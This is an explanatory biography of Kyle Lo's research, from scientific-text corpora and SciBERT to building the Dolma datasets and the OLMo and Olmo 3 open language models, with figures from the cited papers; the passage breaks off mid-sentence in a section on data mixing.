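# Kyle Lo: career and research, from Semantic Scholar to OLMo and Microsoft AI

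## Statistics, Semantic Scholar and research on scientific text, to 2022

Kyle Lo studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in particular the text they learn from. He works on Microsoft's Superintelligence team, as the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported in May 2026. Before that he spent about eight years at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, where he co-led the OLMo project on open language models. Unlike most leading AI companies, Ai2 published the text it used to train OLMo, so outsiders can examine what Lo and his colleagues put into a model and test whether they chose well.

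Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large collection, called a corpus, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) whenever it predicts a word badly. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples, can then fit the model to one job. Anyone can download the finished parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data may stay secret. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), which other researchers need to trace the model's behaviour back to its training data.

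Lo earned a master's degree in statistics from the University of Washington, according to his speaker biography in *Olmo 3*, UT Austin's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026. He then worked in Seattle as a data scientist on time series forecasting, statistical machine learning and experimental design, according to an early staff biography on The Org, a company directory. At Ai2 he became an applied research scientist on the team behind Semantic Scholar, a free search engine and data platform for scientific papers.

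His first papers with that team date from the middle of 2018. One, with 23 authors led by Waleed Ammar, described the "literature graph" that the search engine uses, a network of more than 280 million nodes that connects papers, authors and the things papers discuss. Another, led by Lucy Lu Wang, matched equivalent entries in different biomedical vocabularies. A year later Lo was third author on a statistical study in *JAMA Network Open*. The team wrote software to extract the numbers of male and female participants from tables in 43,135 medical articles, compared women's share of participants with their share of patients, and found women substantially underrepresented in 7 of 11 disease categories.

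### A language model for science

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. Researchers could fine-tune it for a new task with fairly few labelled examples. That suited science, where labelling is expensive because it requires experts. But BERT was trained on general text such as Wikipedia. *SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) tested whether the same model would do better on scientific tasks if it were trained on scientific papers instead. Iz Beltagy and Arman Cohan, both at Ai2, went on to work with Lo for years.

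They kept BERT's design but changed its training text and vocabulary. They trained on the full text of 1.14 million papers sampled at random from Semantic Scholar, 82% of them biomedical and 18% from computer science. This corpus had 3.17 billion tokens, close to BERT's 3.3 billion, so a difference in results would be hard to attribute to the amount of text. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, and it breaks any other word into fragments. They built a new vocabulary of the same size from the papers, and it shared only 42% of its entries with the old one. Training took a week on a single cloud machine with eight processor cores.

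The tests included finding the names of diseases and chemicals, classifying the relation between two terms, and working out why one paper cites another. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of all right answers that it finds. After fine-tuning, SciBERT averaged 79.27 and BERT 77.16. SciBERT's gain over BERT was 1.92 points on biomedical tasks, 3.55 on computer science tasks and 0.49 on tasks that mix several fields.

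The largest gain came in computer science, although it was the smaller part of the corpus. Most of that gain came from ACL-ARC, a dataset of citation reasons, where the score rose from 63.91 to 70.98. Elsewhere the improvements were modest but fairly consistent. To find out what caused them, Beltagy and colleagues also trained a version on the same papers with BERT's old vocabulary. The new vocabulary added 0.60 points on average, and they concluded that most of the benefit probably came from training on the papers.

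SciBERT also outscored BioBERT, a model trained on 18 billion tokens of biomedical text, on two of the four datasets they had in common, and scored slightly lower on the other two. It has stayed in use unusually long. In November 2025, *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* still used SciBERT as its starting point.

### Turning papers into data

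Ai2 released SciBERT's parameters but not the papers it was trained on, so nobody else could train a competing model on the same text. S2ORC (pronounced "stork"), a public corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers, partly solved this problem. It included full text for the 8.1 million papers whose PDFs were open access (Lo, Wang and colleagues, *S2ORC*, 2019). Lo and Lucy Lu Wang were equal first authors, and Daniel Weld, a University of Washington professor who also worked at Ai2, was the last author. They first posted the paper in November 2019 and presented it in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology.

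Extracting text from the PDFs was the hard part, because a PDF fixes where each character sits on the page but often doesn't separate paragraphs from captions or footnotes. Semantic Scholar had 31.3 million PDFs. The team removed files that looked like slides, dissertations or reports, which left 30.5 million, and ran two existing programs on those. ScienceParse found titles and authors. GROBID recovered the paragraphs under their headings, the captions, the citations in the text and the reference list. The team then took equations, table contents and page headers out of the running text, and wrote rules to repair GROBID's typical mistakes, such as reading an exponent as a citation. They also dropped records with no title, no author, under 100 characters of text or a main language other than English. The length rule accounted for most of these removals, at 80 million records.

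Next they had to connect each entry in a reference list to the paper it cites. They cut both titles into overlapping three-character pieces and compared the two sets of pieces, N₁ and N₂, in two ways:

J = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

C = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / min(|N₁|, |N₂|)

J is the share of all the pieces in the two titles that occur in both. C is the share of the shorter title's pieces that also occur in the longer one. The final score is 2JC / (J + C), and the entry links to the best-scoring paper if that score is above 0.8. If a citation leaves out a paper's subtitle, C is 1, and the entry can link to that paper only if the short title keeps more than two thirds of the full title's pieces.

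This produced 380.5 million links. In a hand check of 500 links from PDFs, the title was correct in all of them and the authors in 96%. The check covered only links the method had made, so it could not show how many the method missed. The method missed many in the 1.5 million papers that the team processed from LaTeX, the source format common in physics and mathematics. Those papers averaged 21.9 references but only 6.8 links, largely because many physics papers omit titles from their references.

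Lo and colleagues also tested the corpus as training data. They filtered out captions, tables, footnotes and paragraphs with too many symbols, which left 16.4 billion tokens, about five times the size of SciBERT's corpus. They then trained a new BERT on this text for a week, the same time as SciBERT. Only half of the text was biomedicine or computer science, but the new model roughly matched SciBERT on tasks from those two fields, a little ahead on most and behind on a few. The text was therefore clean enough to train on, and including other fields did no obvious harm. Because the training time was held at a week, the experiment could not show how much the extra text helped. The corpus kept growing, and *Analyzing the impact of climate change on critical infrastructure* (2023) put it at 136 million papers, 12.7 million of them with full text.

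Within months, Ai2 used the same pipeline to build CORD-19, a collection of papers on COVID-19 and earlier coronaviruses. It released the collection on 16 March 2020 together with the White House science office, the National Library of Medicine, Microsoft Research and others. Wang and Lo were again equal first authors of the accompanying paper. *CORD-19* (2020) reported 28,000 papers in the first release and more than 140,000 by mid-June. The collection held over a million at its last update, in June 2022, according to *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024).

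Speed made duplicates a problem, since the same paper could arrive from a publisher, a preprint server and a medical archive under different identifiers. The team merged two records only if they shared an identifier and no other identifier conflicted. This left some duplicates in, but the team considered that less harmful than losing papers. Licensing was a harder problem, because many publishers had opened their coronavirus papers for the emergency on differing terms and for an uncertain time. Related work on other infectious diseases often stayed closed. The collection also had too few papers in languages other than English, especially early papers in Chinese.

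Tables caused the most trouble. A separate IBM system extracted 188,000 of them, but the team could match only 33,000 to the right place in a paper's text. Wang and colleagues concluded by criticizing the PDF format, which "mixes visual with semantic information", and asking publishers to provide structured files as well.

CORD-19 became the test material for TREC-COVID, a public evaluation of search engines that Lo helped to organise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and several medical institutions. In each round, the organisers fixed a version of the collection and published a list of topics, such as the origin of the virus or its observed mutations. Teams had a week to submit a ranked list of papers for every topic. The collection was too large to read in full, so medical experts judged a pool of papers drawn from the submitted lists. They graded each paper irrelevant,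 partially relevant or relevant (*Searching Scientific Literature for Answers on COVID-19 Questions*, 2020). The first round had 30 topics, and each later round added five. By the end of the fifth round, in July 2020, 92 teams had submitted 556 entries.

People downloaded CORD-19 more than 200,000 times in its first three months, and clinical researchers used it for systematic reviews. It is much less clear whether any of this improved treatment, and Wang, Lo and their colleagues listed that among the open questions.

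### How much the choice of text matters

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested whether language models trained on large, varied collections of text still needed to be specialized for science or any other field. By then there was reason to doubt the need for models like SciBERT, because BERT's successors had trained on far more text, and more varied text. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, had trained on 160 gigabytes. Suchin Gururangan led the work, and Lo was fourth of seven authors, who also included Beltagy, Doug Downey and Noah Smith.

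They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on text from one subject area, or domain, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining. The four domains were biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.10 billion), news (6.66 billion) and Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). The scientific text came from an internal version of S2ORC. After one pass over a domain, they fine-tuned the model on two classification tasks from it. In task-adaptive pretraining, they instead made 100 passes over the task's own training examples, without the labels. These examples contain very little text, but it closely matches the text in the task.

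Any extra training might help, so the team also trained models on text from an unrelated domain as a control. For the biomedical tasks, for example, they used Amazon reviews.

| Task | RoBERTa alone | Unrelated domain | Own domain | Task text | Own domain, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and protein relations (ChemProt) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts (RCT) | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
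| Reasons for citing a paper (ACL-ARC) | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science abstracts (SciERC) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan news (HyperPartisan) | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

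The figures are F1 scores from Gururangan and colleagues, averaged over five runs. Further pretraining on text from the task's own domain helped on seven tasks and made no difference on the eighth. As a control, pretraining on text from an unrelated domain left the model worse than plain RoBERTa on five tasks. This control is the most convincing part of the paper, because it rules out the explanation that further pretraining on any text would have produced the same gains.

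Some of the individual gains deserve less weight. ACL-ARC shows the largest gain, as it did for SciBERT, but its test set has only 139 examples, and RoBERTa's score on it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The 12-point gain is probably real, but its exact size is very uncertain. The partisan news test has only 65 articles, and its domain gain of 1.6 points is well within the noise. On the large datasets, the differences are reliable and mostly under a point.

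The gains also followed a pattern that the team had predicted. Before any training, they compared the 10,000 most common words in each domain with those in text similar to RoBERTa's original corpus. News and reviews overlapped heavily with that text, and the two scientific domains overlapped much less. The team expected domain training to help most where the overlap was smallest. They used similar text because RoBERTa's developers had never released the original corpus. Gururangan, Lo and their colleagues could not release all of their own data either, because the internal version of S2ORC contained papers under copyright.

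Domain training takes a lot of computation, so they looked for a way to get the same effect with less. They represented a million sentences from the domain, along with the task's own sentences, as points in a shared space where similar sentences lie close together. They then trained on the nearest neighbours of each task sentence. In one experiment with only 500 labelled medical sentences, RoBERTa scored 79.3 without this extra training, 81.7 with 500 neighbours for each sentence, and 82.5 with full domain training. The selected text took up 24 megabytes and the full domain 47 gigabytes, about two thousand times as much. Random sentences from the domain did nearly as well as neighbours in some comparisons, so the evidence for choosing nearest neighbours is weaker than the evidence for training on a small selection of domain text.

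The paper was runner-up for best paper at ACL 2020, according to Lo's biography at NISO, a standards body for publishers and libraries. Lo and his colleagues later used the same method, training the same model on different text and comparing the scores, to test their decisions about Dolma, the pretraining corpus for OLMo.

### Checking, summarising and reading papers

Much of Lo's other work in these years was about helping people to use papers. With David Wadden and others he built SciFact (2020), a set of 1,400 expert-written scientific claims. A program must find abstracts that support or refute each claim and identify the sentences that do so. Systems improved by more than 23 points of F1 in a 2021 competition that Wadden and Lo ran. SciFact-Open (2022) tested such systems on a collection of 500,000 abstracts and showed that the task was harder than the smaller test had suggested, with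 scores falling by at least 15 points.

For *TLDR* (2020), Isabel Cachola, Lo, Cohan and Weld collected 5,400 very short summaries of 3,200 papers, some from the papers' own authors and some from other experts. For Qasper (2021), led by Pradeep Dasigi, specialists wrote 5,049 questions after seeing only a paper's title and abstract, and other specialists answered them from the full text. Models of the time scored at least 27 points below people. Lo also worked with Andrew Head and Marti Hearst, who study how people use software, on ScholarPhi (2021), a reading tool that defines terms and symbols where they appear in a paper. It was one of the prototypes that Ai2 and its partners gathered into the Semantic Reader Project.

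These tools all depended on extracting clean text from PDFs, a problem Lo kept returning to. VILA (2022), by Zejiang Shen, Lo, Wang and others, improved the labelling of a page's parts by giving the model information about which words share a line or block. A 2023 follow-up found that the scores of such models could drop by as much as 20 points on page layouts unlike those in their training data.

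PaperMage (2023), with Lo as first of 17 authors, combined the earlier tools into one free software package. It stores a paper's words with their positions on the page, so that a text model and an image model can work on the same document, and it includes ready-made sequences of processing steps called "recipes". Semantic Scholar used it to process millions of PDFs, and the paper won a best paper award at EMNLP, another large conference in the field. Other groups could replace parts of the package. Collage (2024), a system for extracting information from scientific PDFs, kept PaperMage's representation of the page but replaced its sentence splitter with one based on SciBERT.

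Luca Soldaini, the last-listed author of PaperMage, later led the data work for OLMo with Lo. That work also used PDFs, this time as a source of pretraining text. Ai2 built a tool to extract the text, and the paper describing it, *olmOCR* (2025), cites both S2ORC and PaperMage.

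## Building Dolma and the first OLMo, 2023 to 2024

In autumn 2022, a few Ai2 researchers sent the chipmaker AMD a proposal to train BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on another 300 billion tokens. AMD didn't answer at first. Dirk Groeneveld recalled in a January 2025 interview for Interconnects, the newsletter and podcast of his Ai2 colleague Nathan Lambert, that AMD came back ready to start a month or two after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then the field had moved on from BLOOM, and the group needed a new plan.

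Soldaini dated OLMo's start to 2 February 2023, when 40 or 50 researchers met for half a day to work out what kind of language model Ai2 could build. Lo called the effort "extremely bottom up". Everyone had already promised other work for that year, so OLMo was a side project. The only processors they had for it were AMD's. The original allowance was two million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one processor working for one hour) on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. LUMI was still coming online, so when something went wrong, the team often couldn't tell whether its code or the machine was at fault.

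Meta released its first Llama models at about the same time. The team decided to recreate the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the amount Meta had reported for Llama.

### Why the team built its own corpus

Meta had not released Llama's training text. The team would have used someone else's corpus, but none of the open ones was suitable. It wanted two to three trillion tokens, because recent models had kept improving as their developers added text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) compared the alternatives in *Dolma*. The popular collections C4 and the Pile held 175 billion and 387 billion tokens. ROOTS, the corpus behind BLOOM, had about 400 billion, but only 30% of it was English. Lo was one of its many authors. The developers of the Falcon model had released 580 billion tokens, all from web pages. RedPajama, an imitation of Llama's training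 data, came closest at 1.2 trillion, but it had fewer scientific papers than the team wanted and no social media, and other researchers found that it needed more cleaning.

Its main guides were two company papers. DeepMind had described in detail how it cleaned the text for its Gopher model, but released neither the model nor the data. Meta had disclosed Llama's data sources and the share from each, but not how strictly it had filtered the web pages. Later in 2023, Meta disclosed little about Llama 2's training data beyond its size, two trillion tokens.

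The team followed these recipes wherever they covered a decision, even when it might have preferred something else. It wanted Dolma to resemble the data used to train commercial models, so that research on Dolma would also apply to those models. This is one reason the corpus is only in English. For decisions the recipes didn't cover, the team tried the alternatives and usually kept whichever produced the better model.

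### How a web page got into Dolma

Dolma draws on web pages collected between early 2020 and early 2023 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied more than 250 billion pages since 2007. Common Crawl publishes its copies in large batches called snapshots, and the team used 25 of them.

The team first cleaned the data with an existing program called CCNet, which estimated how likely each page was to be in English and kept those that scored at least 0.5. This removed 61.7% of the data. CCNet also deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages, such as a blog's navigation menu. Together these steps cut the text from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. Because a language test could easily throw out English from outside Britain and America, the team tried it on a collection of English documents from nine countries, and all of them passed.

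The team then removed repeats. If Common Crawl had visited the recipe's address several times, the team kept only one copy. This step removed 53.2% of documents. A second pass removed pages with identical text at different addresses, which made up 14.9% of those left. The team detected repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact record of everything already processed. Bloom filters are fast, but they occasionally flag new text as a repeat.

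The next step applied rules about the form of the text. The Gopher rules required, among other things, between 50 and 100,000 words, a median word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two words from a list of eight common ones such as "the" and "of". A rule from C4 deleted paragraphs that didn't end in punctuation, which would probably remove the recipe's list of ingredients. Developers call such rules "quality filters", a name Soldaini and colleagues disliked because the rules select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological" and can discard something a reader would value.

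Two classifiers then scored each sentence, one for hate and the other for obscene abuse. The team had trained both on forum comments that people had labelled. The software deleted any sentence that scored above 0.4, so it would remove an abusive comment under the recipe without deleting the recipe itself.

The software searched for personal information in the form of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It replaced these with placeholders on pages that had five or fewer, and discarded pages that had six or more. This changed 0.02% of pages and removed 0.001%. The team used simple text patterns because better detectors were too slow for a corpus of this size. The patterns did not cover names or home addresses, so a good deal of personal information almost certainly remains.

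The last step removed repeated paragraphs, such as a note about the author under every post on the blog. It came last because missing paragraphs could have confused the earlier filters. Whatever was left of the recipe joined text from five other kinds of source:

| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| Code (GitHub) | 210 | 411 |
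| Social media (Reddit) | 377 | 89 |
| Scientific papers (Semantic Scholar) | 38.8 | 70 |
| Books (Project Gutenberg) | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | 4,367 | 3,059 |

The papers came from peS2o, a collection that Soldaini and Lo had made from S2ORC. The team kept only longer Reddit posts and comments, dropped comments with fewer than three net votes, and excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or sexually explicit.

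### Testing the choices

The team compared its options through ablations, experiments that changed one choice about the data at a time, as in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. Each test model had 1.2 billion parameters, and its training stopped after 150 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Dolma, because full runs would have cost too much. The eight main test sets covered science questions, reading and common sense.

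For web pages, C4's punctuation rule alone gave better results than either all of the C4 rules or all of the Gopher rules. The punctuation rule combined with the Gopher rules did best, and the team adopted that combination. Filtering toxic text and removing repeated paragraphs improved the results further. The handling of personal details made no difference, unsurprisingly, since it affected so few pages.

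The team did not follow the result of its toxicity experiment, which compared the cutoff of 0.4 with a stricter one of 0.0004. The strict cutoff generally produced a better model, but it removed 29% to 35% of the text, compared with 5.5% to 7.3% for the lenient one. The team had downloaded only as much of Common Crawl as it thought it would need, and the filters together removed much more than it had expected because they flagged mostly different text. Dolma would have missed its target size with the strict cutoff, so the team kept the lenient one and planned to start with more text next time.

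A Reddit comment often makes little sense without the post it answers, so the team tried joining comments into conversations and whole threads into single documents. Keeping posts and comments separate worked better than either, perhaps because joining them added extra formatting.

To test whether code helps a model with tasks other than programming, the team also trained three models on web text containing 0%, 5% and 15% code. The models scored 0, 8.8 and 10.1 on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, and 16.8, 19.3 and 22.0 on WebNLG, a test of turning lists of facts into sentences. None of them solved any of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K directly, but after fine-tuning to write short Python programs for those problems, they solved 11.8%, 14.2% and 14.7%. Adding some code clearly helped, but the evidence for 15% over 5% is weaker because the team trained only one model on each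 mixture and two of the three gaps are small.

The team also varied the share of each source. A model trained only on web pages was worse at predicting code and scientific papers. But raising the share of papers and encyclopedia text from 4.9% to 24.2% barely changed how well a model predicted papers, so a small amount was enough. Ai2 left Dolma's users to choose their own mixture.

The team compared Dolma with five other corpora by measuring how well models trained on each predicted text from hundreds of sources, including newspapers and Reddit forums. The Pile did well because its makers had hand-picked many varied sources. Dolma nearly matched it, although about four fifths of Dolma is web text. Corpora made only of web pages did worse.

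All this evidence comes from small models with short training runs, and Soldaini and colleagues warned that some of their choices might not suit larger models. They also had to leave out several popular tests because people often upload test questions to GitHub, and six complete test sets had ended up in Dolma.

### Who did what

The *Dolma* paper won the Best Resource Paper award at the 2024 ACL conference. It has 36 authors, with Soldaini first and Lo last. According to its contribution statement, Lo and Soldaini led the project and worked on every part of it. They discussed the choice of sources with Ai2's lawyers. Lo designed and wrote the shared processing software with Soldaini and Rodney Kinney, and the filter for personal details with Soldaini and Abhilasha Ravichander.

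Other people did much of the rest. Kinney, Soldaini, Akshita Bhagia and Dustin Schwenk did most of the data collection and the experiments on individual sources. Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik developed the toxicity filter, which Lo helped to evaluate. Groeneveld wrote the Bloom filter, and Jesse Dodge and Ian Magnusson developed the method for finding test questions in the corpus. Groeneveld, Dodge and Iz Beltagy, who led the OLMo project, coordinated the data work with the rest of the project.

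Lo's credit for the model itself is narrower. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists him under the construction of Dolma and names Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith as the project's leaders.

### The first OLMo

Ai2 released OLMo in February 2024, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It also published the training data, code and logs and more than 500 checkpoints, so other researchers could reconstruct which text the model had seen at each training step.

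The larger model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens. It averaged 69.3 on eight tests, close to Llama 2 at 70.5 and well above Pythia, an earlier model with open data, at 63.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 28.3, where guessing would give 25. Newer models soon made these scores irrelevant, and researchers who still use the first OLMo do so mainly because they can see its data.

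Two results bear on the choices made for Dolma. OLMo was good at predicting web text but learned to predict papers and Wikipedia less efficiently than some rivals, probably because 88.8% of its training text came from the web. When Groeneveld and colleagues gave OLMo prompts designed to draw out hateful text, 81.4% of its replies were toxic. Later training as a chat assistant cut that share to 1.7%. The lenient toxicity filter clearly did not make the model safe by itself, and how much it helped is unknown because the team did not train a 7-billion-parameter model without it.

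### Objections to publishing the data

Because Ai2 released its training data, it had to answer many questions that companies can avoid by keeping theirs secret. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages probably included copyrighted text and that no tool could reliably find it in a corpus this large. They considered the law unsettled. Some American scholars thought that training on such text could count as fair use. Lo and seven others wrote Ai2's 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, which recognised limits to fair use. The team left out Books3, a collection of books that Llama was trained on and that was already the subject of lawsuits. It defended the remaining sources partly by saying that they were public and that other developers already trained on them. This defence explains why Dolma resembles other training data, but it doesn't address the concerns of writers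 who object to all such use.

The team did not ask the people who wrote the text for permission. An ethics committee with members from inside and outside Ai2 reviewed the plans. The team considered data trusts and licensing, which would let people consent, but no leading model had used data gathered that way, so the result would not have resembled the models the team wanted to study. Ai2 instead provides a form for people who want their personal details removed. Removal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

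Someone could also use the data or the model to do harm. Groeneveld and colleagues accepted this risk. They argued that a stricter licence for OLMo would not remove the danger, because similar models were already available under permissive licences. They also argued that openness would speed up research on preventing harm. The first argument holds only if an open model is no more capable than those already available, which was true of OLMo in 2024.

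At first Ai2 was more cautious with the data than with the model. It released OLMo's code and parameters under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but released the Dolma corpus in August 2023 under its own licence, ImpACT. Ai2 classed Dolma as "medium risk", and anyone who wanted it had to give contact details and accept limits on its use.

On 15 April 2024 Ai2 switched Dolma to ODC-By, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data as long as they credit the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) attributes the change to feedback from researchers, who had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as working out what closed models had trained on. The change also strengthened OLMo's claim to be open source. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant thought that OLMo now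 probably met the organisation's definition of open-source AI. But the new licence weakened one of the team's answers on privacy, because it removed the limits on access and use that Dolma's documentation had cited as protection for people whose details were in the corpus.

### Dolma 1.7

Two days later Ai2 released Dolma 1.7, a new version of the corpus, and a model trained on it. The corpus drew on more varied sources and filtered web pages more precisely, according to Ai2's newsletter (2024). Ai2 now removed near-duplicates as well as exact copies. The original team had deliberately avoided using a trained model to judge the quality of web pages, but Dolma 1.7 used one. According to VentureBeat, this classifier was trained on about 25 gigabytes of examples, with adult sites and fake news among the bad ones.

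The new training also added a stage after the main run, in which the model trained on another 50 billion tokens from a selected part of Dolma while the size of each adjustment to its parameters shrank to zero. The selection included all the available Wikipedia text, mathematical web pages and a collection of worked tasks called Flan. It left out ordinary web pages and used the other sources in roughly equal amounts.

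The new model, which has 7 billion parameters like the old one, scored 52 on MMLU, a gain of 24 points. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) attributes the gain to a combination of better data, the second stage of training and changes to the model's design, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. However, Soldaini and colleagues reported a significant improvement from the new corpus when they kept the model the same.

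## Data and evaluation for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, 2024 to early 2026

With OLMo 2, Ai2 made midtraining, a short extra stage of training it had tried in April 2024, a regular part of its method. It released the first OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, in November 2024. Ai2 first trained them on trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Midtraining then used a much smaller, more carefully chosen selection and took 5% to 10% of the computation. Lo and Soldaini led the data work, and Lo is fourth author of the paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025).

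For the first stage, the team used DCLM, a set of filtered web pages that another open project had published, instead of building its own web collection as it had before. DCLM supplied 3.71 trillion of the 3.9 trillion tokens. The rest was code, papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, some of it from Dolma.

The second stage was meant to repair particular weaknesses. Early versions of OLMo 2 did worse than similar models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the small Dolma test models had been unable to solve. Walsh and colleagues therefore assembled 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic text written by language models. They combined samples of this with the best web pages, papers, encyclopedia text and worked tasks. The smaller model's average on three mathematics tests rose from 12.7 before midtraining to 41.7 after it, according to the Olmo 3 technical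 paper (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its code average rose only from 7.1 to 10.4.

The team ran midtraining three times on the smaller model, with the text in a different order each time, and averaged the parameters of the three resulting models. Averaging added little to the mathematics score, since the separate runs had already scored between 40.4 and 41.4.

### Small trials for midtraining data

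A full midtraining run takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate dataset, so the OLMo 2 team introduced a smaller trial called a microanneal. In the standard version that Ai2 later used for Olmo 3, a partly trained model trains on 5 billion tokens from the candidate dataset and 5 billion from the web while the learning rate falls. The team then compares its scores with those of a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

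The second model is a control, like the unrelated domains in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. The original microanneals had no control and measured only how much a model improved during the trial. Ettinger and colleagues still reported many of their mathematics results without one, so those gains probably overstate what the datasets contributed.

### What Lo said about data work

Lambert asked in the January 2025 Interconnects interview whether data was an infinite hill to climb. Lo agreed, but thought the same was true of everything else in model building. A larger pool helps because a team can then filter strictly and still have enough text, which the builders of Dolma had been unable to do. The filters also affect one another, so even their order is worth testing. (Software produced the transcript, and Interconnects cautions that it did a poor job of telling the speakers apart, so the attributions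 to Lo are probable rather than certain.)

Lo said that intuition is enough for the first version of a dataset, because people can look at the text and see what makes sense. By about the second revision, it is hard to tell what is good for a language model, so the team has to try many things. The more experiments it ran on an idea, the more likely the idea was to work. But a team that tries many changes will also find some that look good by chance.

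Lo described two competing views of training data. In the first, once text is clean enough for training to run smoothly, the best collection is the most varied one. In the second, which he called "domain effects all the way down", a model keeps getting better at a task as its training text becomes more like that task. He thought a team should organise itself according to which view it holds. A team that believes in variety should put its people on finding new kinds of data and making pretraining efficient and stable, while one that believes in domain effects should decide what the model is for and work backwards from that, changing the data at every stage.

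Lo saw midtraining as a practical measure. He said a perfectly run organisation would have no boundaries between stages, but real training runs take so long that circumstances change during them. A team might sign a deal for new data or find a bug three trillion tokens into a run, and midtraining lets it respond without starting again. Lo advised postponing anything expensive or risky for as long as possible, because a team can try a late change several times. He also thought that midtraining softened the abrupt shift from web text to the conversations used in later training, but he knew of no clear case where it had helped a model acquire specific knowledge.

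Lambert also asked whether a lab that kept its data secret could make faster progress. Lo said it could, and called preparing data for release "such a time sink". Soldaini added that people often offered to sell data to Ai2 but would not let it publish what it bought.

### The text for Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Lo's role now extended beyond data. The contribution statement lists him as one of five technical leaders, with Soldaini, Lambert, Pradeep Dasigi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi. It also lists him under training methods, data collection, data experiments and evaluation.

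The team built its own web collection again, from 104 Common Crawl snapshots instead of the 25 in Dolma. The team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion, and deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion. The team then deleted near-copies, such as the same article under a different page header, and cut long passages that were repeated across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents.

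The largest new source was academic PDFs, which replaced the peS2o collection. Ai2's crawler gathered 238 million of them. It obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and avoided paywalled pages. The team extracted the text with the first version of olmOCR. Jake Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo trained olmOCR 2 (2025) using automatic tests of its output, but it came too late to be used for this collection.

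PDFs include bank statements and other private papers, so Dolma's simple search for personal details would not have been enough. Ettinger and colleagues used one language model to find personal information and another to identify the type of document. They removed documents that linked personal information to an individual, unless the document was of a type intended for the public, such as a conference paper, where an author's name and employer are normal. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs that had reached that step.

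All the sources together made a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, called Dolma 3. The team selected a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it:

| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mix (billions of tokens) | Share of mix | Mix as a multiple of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
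| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX (arXiv) | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A multiple above 1 means the model saw the source more than once on average. In a thread on 20 November 2025, Lo singled out three methods behind the new model: mixing sources when some are scarce, repeating better text more often, and using different tests for small and large experiments.

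### Mixing sources under a limit

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how the team chose the shares. Mayee Chen, who was at Stanford and Ai2, led the work, with Lo and Soldaini as mentors. The method starts with a "swarm" of very small models, each with 30 million parameters, that train on different mixtures. It then fits a formula that predicts a model's score on each test from the mixture:

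fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of shares, and cᵢ and aᵢ are numbers fitted for test i. The score is in bits per byte, a length-adjusted measure that falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The method searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted average score.

Left to itself, this calculation can ask for far more text than exists. Chen and colleagues therefore added a limit for each source j:

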